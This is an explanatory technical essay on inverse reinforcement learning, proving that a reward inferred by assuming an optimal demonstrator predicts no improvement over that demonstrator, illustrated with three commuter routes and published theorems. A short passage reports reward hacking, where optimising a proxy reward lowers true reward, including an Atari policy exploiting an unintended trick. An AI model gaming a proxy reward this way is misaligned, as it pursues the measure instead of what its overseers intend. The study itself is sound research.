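# Why a reward inferred by assuming an optimal demonstrator cannot justify beating the demonstrator

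## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and what beating the demonstrator means

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did, such as a commuter's trips, a pilot's control inputs or a physician's treatment decisions. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, higher for the situations the person prefers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem in its machine-learning form. Rudolf Kálmán had posed a version for control engineering in 1964, and economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have developed much the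 same mathematics.

The demonstrator is the person whose recorded behaviour supplies the data. In many experiments it is a computer program, often a partly trained one. Demonstrators make mistakes, so a machine that has worked out the goal could perhaps pursue it more competently than the demonstrator did. Whether the inferred reward supports that hope depends on the assumptions made about those mistakes when inferring it.

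### States, actions, policies and return

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (the car's position and the traffic around it, say), the decision-maker takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R attaches a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

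J(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive states, E is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher return on R.

The demonstrator is trying to obtain the true reward, R*. The learner never sees R* and fits an inferred reward, R̂, to the data.

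Specifying a separate reward for each of millions of states is unwieldy, so many methods compute the reward from features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. One feature indicates whether the car has just hit another, a second whether it is in the middle lane, and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Choosing the weights is hard. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights.

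A policy's feature counts, Φ(π), are the expected totals of each feature over a whole run, discounted as before. Return is the weights times the feature counts, J(π, R) = w · Φ(π), so two policies with equal feature counts have equal returns whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose feature counts are within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights of bounded size, the new policy's true return is within ε of the demonstrator's, even if the inferred weights are wrong. This guarantees that the policy nearly matches the demonstrator, but gives no reason to expect it to do better.

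### Fitting a reward, then optimising a policy on it

The learner first fits a reward to the demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes a setting in which the data are a fixed log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The learner then runs ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error (usually in a simulator), to find a policy with a high return on the inferred reward. Most algorithms repeat both steps many times, refitting the reward after comparing the latest policy with the demonstrations, but the final policy's behaviour still comes from the last inferred reward.

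A simpler way to use the same data is to train a policy, by supervised learning, to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This cloned policy needs no theory of what the demonstrator wants. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) also points out that recovering the reward is harder than learning a policy, and impossible from demonstrations alone. So why infer a reward?

One reason to infer a reward is that it carries over to new conditions. Abbeel and Ng observed that replaying an expert's path down a motorway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. Economists make a similar argument about government policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone could hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated Danish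 car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what those preferences would lead to under other rates.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list transfer, interpretability and the need to outperform humans among the usual reasons for inferring a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's policy. Outperforming humans demands much more of the reward than the other two. A reward provides a standard by which the demonstrator's actions can count as mistakes, which a cloned policy lacks, but it has to be the right standard. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that when the purpose is imitation, it does not much matter whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. It matters more when the goal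 is to do better than the demonstrator, because the reward must then be right about behaviour that the data may hardly contain.

The largest published application shows that a learned reward can transfer across many tasks, but it does not address whether the learner can beat the demonstrator. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward to recorded trips on a network of about 200 million states, with road segments as states and turns as actions. Every destination makes a slightly different decision problem. A directly learned policy would need separate instructions for each destination, whereas a single set of rewards on road segments serves them all. With the new system, the suggested route exactly matched the route travelled on about 50 percent of driving trips worldwide, up from about 43 percent.

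The paper calls this an improvement in route quality, and so do Rawat and Rust. But the measure is agreement with travellers, so a suggestion better than the road the traveller took would count as a miss. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, describes a case in Nottingham where the old system sent drivers on a detour around a gate that was almost never closed. The new system learned from drivers' trips to send them through it. This was an improvement over the old software, but the drivers already knew about the gate.

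### Three routes

Suppose two commuters, one "noisy" and one "habitual", supply the data. Every morning, each chooses between routes A, B and C, whose true rewards are 10, 6 and 0. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting doesn't matter.

| Demonstrator | Route A (true reward 10) | Route B (6) | Route C (0) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 7.8 |
| Habitual | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6.6 |

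The noisy commuter's average reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8. This is the weights-times-counts formula from above if each route is treated as one feature, with the percentages as feature counts and the true rewards as weights. The learner sees the percentages but not the rewards.

Both commuters want the same thing, but they fall short of it in different ways. The noisy one chooses the right route more often than not, with errors scattered over the other two. The habitual one takes B twice as often as A, perhaps from a routine formed before A opened. A mistake is systematic if the demonstrator makes it more often than the right choice in the same situation.

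*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines beating the demonstrator as achieving a higher expected return on R* than the demonstrations' average. It also gives a stricter definition, a higher return than the single best demonstration. Nobody can meet the stricter definition with these routes, because both commuters sometimes take A and no route is better than A. The average is the relevant standard for a demonstrator who knows how to do the task well but does so unreliably. Always taking A beats the noisy commuter's average return by 2.2 and the habitual commuter's by 3.4.

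### Predicted gain and true gain

Those two figures are true gains. The true gain of a new policy is J(new policy, R*) − J(demonstrator, R*), which the learner cannot compute because R* is hidden. The learner can compute the predicted gain, which is the same difference on the inferred reward, J(new policy, R̂) − J(demonstrator, R̂).

The predicted gain and the true gain can have opposite signs. Suppose a learner watches the noisy commuter and, through some flaw in its method, infers rewards of 5 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. Under those rewards the commuter averages 5.4 and always taking B scores 8, so the predicted gain is 2.6. Under the true rewards the commuter averages 7.8 and always taking B scores 6, so the true gain is −1.8. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this sort of outcome reward hacking, where optimising a proxy produces a policy that earns less true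 reward than the starting policy. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the states and actions the starting policy visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the two can therefore diverge without limit everywhere else, where a strong optimiser may well end up.

The size of a predicted gain also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the predicted gain by ten but does not change which policies are best. Unless the method fixes the scale, only the sign of the gain means much.

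A policy can also achieve a true gain that the inferred reward gave no reason to expect. If the inferred reward is zero for every route, all policies have a predicted gain of zero, and a program that breaks ties alphabetically will choose A and collect a true gain of 2.2 over the noisy commuter. That gain is luck, because the same program would do worse than the commuter by 7.8 if the labels on A and C were swapped. For an inferred reward to justify expecting a true gain, the predicted gain has to be positive, and there has to be some reason, before anyone checks the outcome, to think that R̂ and R* agree on which of the two policies is better.

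Luck of this kind is hard to rule out from results alone. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues fitted rewards to ranked recordings of weak play in eight Atari video games, trained a new policy on each reward, and checked how well predicted returns tracked true ones. In Q\*bert the best demonstration scored 800 and the new policy averaged more than 32,000, even though the inferred reward tracked the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable way of luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. A reader who saw only the policy's score would wrongly conclude that the inferred reward matched the game's true score. In Hero, where the tracking was also poor, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the new policy scored zero. In five of the other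 games the predicted returns did follow the true ones, even for play better than any in the data, so there is much better reason to think those gains were not just luck.

### The assumption that links reward to behaviour

The percentages in the route table do not determine a reward by themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward whatever, some way of turning rewards into behaviour produces that policy from that reward. The proof is a line long: imagine a person who behaves in the same way no matter what they want. A commuter who loves route C and is dreadful at getting there fits the noisy data perfectly. Every method of inference therefore has to assume something about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate identify three assumptions that underlie most of the field:

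- Under the optimality assumption, no policy has a higher return than the demonstrator on the reward that the learner infers.
- Under the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir used in 2007, the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(beta × value), where an action's value is the return that follows from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher beta means fewer mistakes.
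- Under the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for noisy records of real driving, the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness.

For a single choice such as the commuter's, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models give the same probabilities once their noise settings match. In longer tasks they can differ, because the bonus for later randomness adds to the value of earlier actions. Kang also proves that the maximum-entropy model fits behaviour exactly as well as a standard model in economics, in which people choose perfectly but have private reasons that vary from day to day. Under that model, the noisy commuter's trips on B might not be mistakes, and no amount of trip data could show whether they are.

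The rewards consistent with both the data and the chosen assumption form the feasible reward set, which usually has many members. The true reward belongs to this set only if the assumption is true of the demonstrator. Neither commuter is optimal under R*, since each takes the worthless route C one morning in ten when A is open. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still describes an optimal demonstrator as the field's typical assumption. Under that assumption, no policy can have a predicted gain above zero.

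## Why the optimality assumption predicts no improvement

Written out, the optimality assumption is an inequality that holds for every policy π the learner could adopt:

J(π, R̂) ≤ J(demonstrator, R̂)

The learner now optimises R̂ to obtain a new policy. If the optimisation works perfectly, no policy has a higher return on R̂ than the new one, including the demonstrator's. By the inequality, the new policy's return is also no higher than the demonstrator's, so the two returns are equal and the predicted gain is zero. If the optimisation falls short, the predicted gain is negative.

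This argument holds regardless of the amount of data, the choice of features or the power of the optimiser. It also holds when the learner is uncertain which reward is right. If the learner spreads its belief over many rewards that all satisfy the inequality, the gain over the demonstrator it expects from any given policy is an average of numbers that are each zero or less, so it cannot be positive.

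A lucky tie-break can still bring a true gain, but the inferred reward gives no reason to expect one.

### The rewards that make a demonstrator optimal

Checking the inequality one policy at a time is slow even in a tiny task. A task with ten states and three actions has 59,049 policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a much shorter test for rewards that depend only on the state.

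Call the demonstrator's action in each state action 1. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that action, and Pₐ the same table for some alternative a. Let V list the demonstrator's return from each starting state. That return is the reward now plus γ times the return from the next state, so V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator is optimal for R if and only if, for every alternative a and in every state,

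(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In words, the demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from Bellman's optimality principle, by which a policy is optimal exactly when taking a different action once and then resuming the policy would never raise the return. The ten-state task now needs only 20 inequalities, one for each of the two alternative actions in each state. All are linear in R, so standard linear-programming software can find rewards that satisfy them.

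The solutions make up the feasible reward set of one optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues describe the same kind of set in a way that makes the zero gain easy to see. A reward r, which may now depend on the action too, belongs to the set if there is some list of numbers v(s), one per state, that meets two conditions:

- In every state and for every action, v(s) is at least r(s, a) plus γ times the average of v over the next states.
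- The average of v over the starting states equals the demonstrator's return on r.

The first condition makes v(s) an upper bound on the return any policy can achieve from state s onwards. The second means that the demonstrator achieves this bound. No policy can therefore beat the demonstrator on r, and the same is true for every reward in the feasible set, because each has a v that satisfies both conditions.

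Some rewards in the set are useless. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits any demonstrator. Kim and colleagues exclude it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, but a reward that is the same for every state and action still meets both requirements.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose among the feasible rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they used two criteria: a large gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, and small rewards overall. These criteria select a more informative reward. But a large gap makes any departure from the demonstrator's behaviour look much worse, so the demonstrator looks even better compared with everyone else. Ng and Russell knew that real demonstrators fall short of optimal behaviour, and listed this among the problems for later research.

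### The optimality assumption on the three routes

A third commuter chooses route B every morning. This choice is optimal under any reward function that gives B at least as much as A or C. The true rewards of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C don't meet that condition. A learner that assumes the commuter is optimal might infer rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. It would then recommend B every day and predict no gain, although switching to A would increase the true reward by 4.

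The noisy commuter, who takes the routes 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, is optimal only if

0.6 r(A) + 0.3 r(B) + 0.1 r(C) ≥ the largest of r(A), r(B) and r(C)

The left side is a weighted average that gives every route some weight, so it can equal the largest route value only if all the values are equal. Every reward in the feasible set therefore makes A, B and C worth the same.

The habitual commuter, with 30, 60 and 10 percent, has the same feasible set, because the percentages make no difference as long as none is zero. Someone who never makes mistakes and still takes all three routes must be indifferent between them, so the frequencies reflect only habit or chance. Under the optimality assumption, the noisy commuter's 60 percent is therefore no evidence of a preference for A, although it would suggest one to most people.

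Brown and colleagues, in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, describe this geometrically. Each rival policy cuts the space of possible reward weights in two, and we keep only the weights under which the demonstrator does at least as well as the rival. The cuts leave a broad wedge of weights for the commuter who always takes B, but only the line on which the routes tie for a commuter who mixes all three.

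### Near-optimal fits

Few people do the same thing every time, so the exact inequality would often leave a learner with only ties. Suppose the fit allows a slack δ:

J(π, R̂) ≤ J(demonstrator, R̂) + δ for every policy π

The predicted gain can now be positive, but it cannot exceed the slack δ. If the slack is the tolerance at which an algorithm stops, a positive predicted gain is only leftover fitting error. If the slack is instead a deliberate estimate of how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, whoever chose it also chose the upper limit on the predicted gain.

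Even a correct slack may not show which policy would improve on the demonstrator. The noisy commuter's true return is 2.2 below that of always taking A, so setting δ to 2.2 makes the true rewards of 10, 6 and 0 feasible. But it also allows rewards of 4, 6 and 0, under which always taking B has a predicted gain of 1.8, and rewards of 0, 0 and 2, under which always taking C has the same predicted gain. Compared with the commuter's true return, always taking B would lose 1.8 and always taking C would lose 7.8. Several demonstrators with different stated limits can rule out more rewards, but one demonstrator with one limit leaves all three sets of rewards feasible.

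### A guarantee that the assumption rules out

Brown and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. It concerns a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Three quantities matter:

- The demonstrator's shortfall is J(best policy, R*) − J(demonstrator, R*), where the best policy is the one that is optimal for the true reward.
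- The feature-count error, ε_Φ, is the largest difference in any one feature count between that best policy and the learner's new policy.
- The reward error, e_max, is the largest difference between R* and R̂ in any state.

The new policy is guaranteed to have a higher true return than the demonstrator if

shortfall > ε_Φ + 2e_max / (1 − γ)

The proof bounds how far the new policy can fall below the best policy. Part of that shortfall comes from the difference in their feature counts, and this part is at most ε_Φ because the weights add up to at most 1. The rest comes from errors in the reward, which over a whole run can add up to at most e_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_max / (1 − γ). In the worst case, the errors overstate the new policy's return by that much and understate the best policy's return by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. The new policy's shortfall is therefore no larger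 than the right-hand side. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that, the new policy does better than the demonstrator.

This looks encouraging for anyone with a poor demonstrator and a fairly accurate reward. The trouble is that a reward inferred under the optimality assumption cannot be accurate when the demonstrator is poor. To see why, split the shortfall into a part measured on R̂ and a part due to the difference between R* and R̂:

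shortfall = [J(best policy, R̂) − J(demonstrator, R̂)] + [accumulated error for the best policy − accumulated error for the demonstrator]

The first bracket is zero or negative, because R̂ rates the demonstrator as unbeatable. The second is at most 2e_max / (1 − γ), by the same sum as before. Therefore

shortfall ≤ 2e_max / (1 − γ)

The theorem's guarantee requires the shortfall to be greater than this same quantity plus ε_Φ, which cannot be negative. Under the optimality assumption, this condition cannot hold for any demonstrator, true reward or optimiser.

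With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward error of 0.01, the term 2e_max / (1 − γ) is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a return can reach 100, so a shortfall of 2 is modest. The theorem guarantees improvement on a demonstrator whose shortfall is greater than 2 plus the feature-count error. But if the demonstrator is optimal under R̂, and R̂ is within 0.01 of the true reward in every state, the shortfall is at most 2.

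Now suppose the demonstrator's shortfall is really 5. Rearranged, the inequality gives the smallest reward error that is compatible with calling this demonstrator optimal:

e_max ≥ shortfall × (1 − γ) / 2 = 5 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.025

So the inferred reward must be wrong by at least 0.025 somewhere, or by at least 0.1 if the shortfall is 20. This minimum error grows with the demonstrator's room for improvement, and the actual error can be much larger. For the noisy commuter, whose task is a single decision and so needs no discounting, the formula gives an error of at least 1.1. But every feasible reward gives all three routes the same value, and even the best such value, 5, is off by 5 on both A and C.

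The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so improvement may still be possible when the condition fails. A learner cannot normally check the condition, because all three quantities depend on R*. If the fit allows a slack of δ, the shortfall can be larger by up to δ, and the condition can hold, but only if ε_Φ is smaller than δ. The learner would need a policy whose feature counts were already that close to those of the best policy.

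Brown and colleagues give a similar explanation for why imitation seldom beats the demonstrator. They write that most methods either copy the behaviour directly or "find a reward function that makes the demonstrator appear near optimal".

### Why no departure from optimality is harmless

An inferred reward can have the wrong numerical values and still identify the best policy. Skalse and Abate asked how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's assumption before the inferred reward gets the best policy wrong.

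Skalse and Abate use two standards for a good enough reward. The lenient standard requires R̂ to have the same optimal policies as R*, and the strict one requires R̂ to rank all policies in the same order as R*. Under either standard, an assumption about the demonstrator is admissible if a learner with unlimited data always infers a good enough reward when the assumption is true. The assumption is robust to a particular misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed and actual behaviour) if the learner still infers a good enough reward despite that mismatch. Skalse and Abate consider only mismatches where the actual behaviour is possible under the learner's assumption, since otherwise the outcome would depend on how a given program handles data that the assumption rules out.

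Their Theorem 3.3 shows that the optimality assumption is not admissible by the strict standard, because an optimal demonstrator does not reveal the order of all policies. By the lenient standard, the assumption is admissible only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action in each state, and even then it is not robust to any misspecification.

Under this version of the assumption, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they have the same optimal policies, so each possible behaviour points to a single group of rewards. A demonstrator who departs from what is optimal for R* will look like an optimal demonstrator with a different goal. The commuter who takes B every day out of habit, with A open and better, behaves just like someone for whom B really is best, so the learner can't tell the two apart and infers the wrong optimal policy. The learner also goes wrong with the noisy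 commuter, because Skalse and Abate disregard how often a demonstrator takes each optimal action, for the same reason that the percentages dropped out above. If the commuter takes all three routes, the learner infers that all three are optimal.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) repeats the result with one small exception to its first part. If there is one state and two actions, knowing which action is better determines the ranking of all policies, since a policy is better the more often it takes that action. Outside such marginal cases, Skalse and Abate expect that two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the remaining policies very differently.

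Under the theorem's standard, a reward either passes or fails, so a trivial error counts the same as a disastrous one. Skalse calls this the main limitation of the analysis in a later summary of the Skalse and Abate paper. If route A were worth 6.01 instead of 10, the commuter who always takes B would still mislead the learner about the best route, but the learner would lose only 0.01 a day by following it. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that small lapses by the demonstrator are harmless, but how much harm they do depends on the task.

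### What an optimal demonstration leaves open

Even a perfect demonstrator reveals little about the options they reject. The standard example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, which Castro, Li and Zhang wrote in 2011 and posted in 2019. Brown and colleagues adapted one of its propositions as the first proposition in their own paper.

Three actions, a, b and c, lead from a starting state to three different states. The true reward is highest after a, and it is lower after b than after c by an arbitrarily large margin. An optimal demonstrator takes a. A learner who sees only this can infer a reward of 1 for the state after a and 0 for the other two. This inferred reward belongs to the feasible set because the demonstrator is optimal under it, and its optimal policy is also optimal under the true reward. But it rates b and c as equally bad, even though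 c may be a minor inconvenience and b a catastrophe.

Castro and colleagues built a larger example in a simulated room of 16 by 16 squares. Being in an even row was clearly better than being in an odd one, but the optimal policy didn't show this. They gave the learner one feature per square, so it could have represented the true reward exactly. They then ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which repeatedly searches for the weights that make the expert outscore all the policies found so far by the widest margin. The resulting policy ignored the difference between the rows. Castro and colleagues' own method, which also used examples of worse behaviour labelled as worse, learned to avoid the odd rows, and its policies had an advantage of at least 20 percent, measured against the optimal policy's performance. This experiment is weak evidence, because the paper leaves out the plots of the resulting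 policies and Castro warns in the preface that he would not submit it for review in its current form. Readers can check the three-action example by hand, without an experiment.

The same gap in the data matters more when the demonstrator is not optimal. If someone correctly tells the learner that B, the route the commuter takes every morning, is not the best one, the learner still can't tell from the trips how A compares with C, because the commuter has never taken either. Switching to A would gain 4 and switching to C would lose 6, but the past trips are equally consistent with either being the improvement.

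## Where improvement can still come from under that assumption

Policies trained on rewards inferred this way sometimes beat the demonstrator. This is consistent with the zero-gain proof, which covers only the predicted gain of the behaviour the learner fitted, in the conditions where the demonstrator acted. Outside these limits, a true gain is possible, but it has to come from something other than the demonstrations.

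### Ties and small samples

The noisy commuter takes all three routes, so the inferred reward ranks them equally. A learner that picks a route at random earns (10 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 5.33 on average, well below the commuter's 7.8. To do better, the learner needs a tie-breaking rule based on information that the inferred reward doesn't provide. A rule that favours shorter routes will do well if shorter routes are better, but the gain then comes from the rule rather than the inferred reward.

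A small sample can also produce a gain, because the learner fits the recorded trips and not the commuter's real habits. Suppose the record covers only two mornings and the learner chooses at random between the routes in it:

| Recorded trips | Probability | Learner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 36% | 10 |
| A and B | 36% | 8 |
| A and C | 12% | 5 |
| B and B | 9% | 6 |
| B and C | 6% | 3 |
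| C and C | 1% | 0 |

In the first row the learner wrongly concludes that the commuter always takes A, and gains 2.2 from the error. But averaged over all six rows, the learner earns exactly 7.8, the same as the commuter. With three recorded trips the average drops to 7.52, and with many trips it approaches 5.33, since all three routes will then appear in the record. More data makes this learner worse because it sees more of the commuter's mistakes and, assuming the commuter is optimal, treats them as good choices.

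Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method is similarly two-sided, because the new policy does almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly". With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and returns no larger than 10, about 2,900 recorded runs are enough to bring the true returns of the new policy and the demonstrator within 1 of each other with 95 percent confidence, but the bound gives no reason to expect the new policy's return to be the higher one.

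### Situations the demonstrator never met

Suppose roadworks close route B, and the commuter who has always taken B must choose between A and C. The past trips can't show which is better, because the learner may give untaken paths any rewards below the expert's, as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) points out.

Researchers usually deal with this by restricting the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of chosen features. If the features are travel time and tolls, the learner may be able to infer something about A from trips on B. It might then choose A on a morning when the commuter, flustered by the roadworks, would have chosen C. That would be a real improvement only if the designer was right that time and tolls are what matter on every route.

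Whether the inferred reward predicts this gain depends on how far the optimality assumption extends. If the demonstrator is optimal in every state, including the morning of the roadworks, the predicted gain is zero. If the assumption covers only the situations in the record, the predicted gain elsewhere can be positive, but nothing in the record supports that prediction. In unfamiliar situations, where a cloned policy has no demonstrations to copy, a learned reward may well lead to better choices than the clone makes, but those choices may be no better than the demonstrator's would have been.

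When the learner has to estimate the effects of actions from the expert's own runs, Syed and Schapire have it treat any action the expert rarely tried as leading to a "dead state". This prevents the learner from basing a plan on consequences that nobody has observed.

### A faster body or different dynamics

The optimality assumption means only that the demonstrator could not have followed a better policy. A learner with better equipment has other options. If a bicycle courier takes the quickest possible route and needs 30 minutes, a learner on a motorbike might need 15. Under a reward for fast delivery, the predicted gain is positive and may be real, but it comes from the motorbike, since the courier was already optimal for someone on a bicycle. Even with a perfect reward, the learner can do no better than an optimal courier on the same motorbike.

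The reward also has to remain correct in the new conditions. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three standard assumptions (optimality, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy) can guarantee this once the dynamics change, that is, once actions lead to next states with different probabilities.

Suppose the courier's usual bridge keeps the parcel dry 90 percent of the time. If the reward is 10 for a dry parcel and 0 for a wet one, a crossing is worth 9 on average. It is also worth 9 if the reward is 8 for a dry parcel and 18 for a wet one. The second pair of rewards is absurd, but under all three assumptions only the average affects behaviour, so no number of recorded crossings can rule it out. Now suppose the motorbike changes the chance of a dry parcel to 50 percent. A crossing is then worth 5 under the first pair and 13 under the second. If another route is worth 7, it is better than the bridge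 under the first pair but worse under the second.

A similar problem arises if the learner discounts the future at a different rate. Any reward that fits the demonstrator at a discount factor of 0.9 still fits if we add 90 for entering a café, subtract 10 for each extra step spent inside, and subtract 100 for leaving. These changes cancel out at 0.9, where a penalty of 100 one step later counts as 90. A learner with a discount factor of 0.8 counts that penalty as only 80, so it gains 10 from every one-step café stop.

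In a 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate wrote that if the dynamics or discounting changed only slightly, the inferred reward would presumably still lead to similar policies. In a 2024 paper, they proved that this is not guaranteed. After any change in the dynamics, two rewards that fit the demonstrator equally well can be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, in tasks where actions affect what happens next. In the bridge example, rewards of −991 for a dry parcel and 9,009 for a wet one also average 9 when the parcel stays dry 90 percent of the time. At 89 percent they average 109, and more extreme pairs could change the average by any amount.

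These theorems assume that any reward is possible, so a designer can avoid their conclusions by ruling some rewards out. Skalse and Abate give the example of a task known to reward only one transition, where the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Similarly, someone who knows that wet parcels are never worth more than dry ones could rule out the absurd rewards for the bridge.

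Another remedy is to watch the demonstrator in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to request each demonstration. They assume the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known level of randomness. They prove that the learner's loss in a new environment has two parts, one that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and one that comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce the second part.

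They tested this on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, each method had to act in 1,000 environments it had never seen, and the measure was its largest shortfall from the best possible policy. In one version of the test, where the ten training environments all differed from each other to about the same extent, the shortfalls were:

| Method | Largest shortfall in new environments |
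|---|---|
| Reward inferred from ten environments, chosen actively | 0.029 |
| Reward inferred from ten environments, taken in turn | 0.032 |
| Cloned policy from one environment | 0.151 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 |

The reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's behaviour, even though transfer is a common reason to infer a reward. Almost all of the improvement here came from the variety of environments. Choosing environments actively mattered more when some were much more informative than others. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, the active learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no reachable goal, where an expert's random wandering shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

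### Features with known signs

Syed and Schapire's method can guarantee an improvement over the demonstrator in the demonstrator's own environment by allowing so few rewards that, in some tasks, none of them makes the demonstrator optimal.

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, but the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The designer therefore has to know whether each feature is good or bad, and reverse the sign of the bad ones, but doesn't have to know how much each feature matters. The fixed sum also sets the scale of the reward, so the size of a predicted gain is now meaningful.

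The learner looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the demonstrator:

v\* = max over π of min over w of [ w · Φ(π) − w · Φ(demonstrator) ]

As before, Φ denotes a policy's feature counts. The learner picks a policy, and an imagined opponent then picks the allowed weights that make that policy perform worst relative to the demonstrator. The resulting value, v\*, is the guaranteed gain, meaning that the chosen policy beats the demonstrator by at least v\* if the true reward has allowed weights.

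The learner may also pick a mixture, which means drawing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. Suppose the demonstrator's counts are (4, 4) and the only other policies have counts of (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the learner commits to either one, the opponent puts all the weight on the other feature and the learner scores 4 less than the demonstrator. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives average counts of (5, 5), which beats the demonstrator by 1 under any weights.

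With mixtures allowed, the advantage is linear in the weights and in the mixing probabilities. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies, and it makes no difference who chooses first:

v\* = min over w of max over π of [ w · Φ(π) − w · Φ(demonstrator) ]

The weights are now fixed before the learner chooses, so the demonstrator's return is a constant and the learner picks the policy with the highest return on those weights. The expression in brackets becomes that highest return minus the demonstrator's return, which is the demonstrator's shortfall. The guaranteed gain therefore equals the demonstrator's smallest shortfall across all allowed rewards.

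The guaranteed gain is positive exactly when no allowed reward makes the demonstrator optimal. No shortfall can be negative, because the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. If an allowed reward makes the demonstrator optimal, the shortfall under that reward is zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. If no allowed reward does, every shortfall is positive. Because the set of allowed weights is closed and bounded, the smallest shortfall is then positive too, and so is the guaranteed gain.

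Suppose the two features are punctuality and comfort. The demonstrator's counts are (3, 4), and the only other policy has counts of (5, 5). Switching to that policy gains 2w₁ + w₂. Because the weights add up to 1, this equals 1 + w₁, which is at least 1. The learner can therefore guarantee a gain of at least 1 without estimating how much the demonstrator cares about comfort.

If the demonstrator's counts are instead (3, 6), switching gains 2w₁ − w₂, or 3w₁ − 1, which is negative whenever punctuality has a weight below one third. The demonstrator is already optimal for those weights, so the guaranteed gain is zero and the safe choice is to copy. If the true weights are equal, the learner misses a gain of 0.5, but it cannot know this.

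The opponent can always put all the weight on a single feature, so the guaranteed gain is the largest margin by which one policy can beat the demonstrator on every feature at once. This is why knowing the signs doesn't help with the three commuting routes. If the features are the percentages of trips on A, B and C, they always add up to 100, so no policy can raise all three. The allowed rewards include one that values the routes equally, under which both commuters are optimal.

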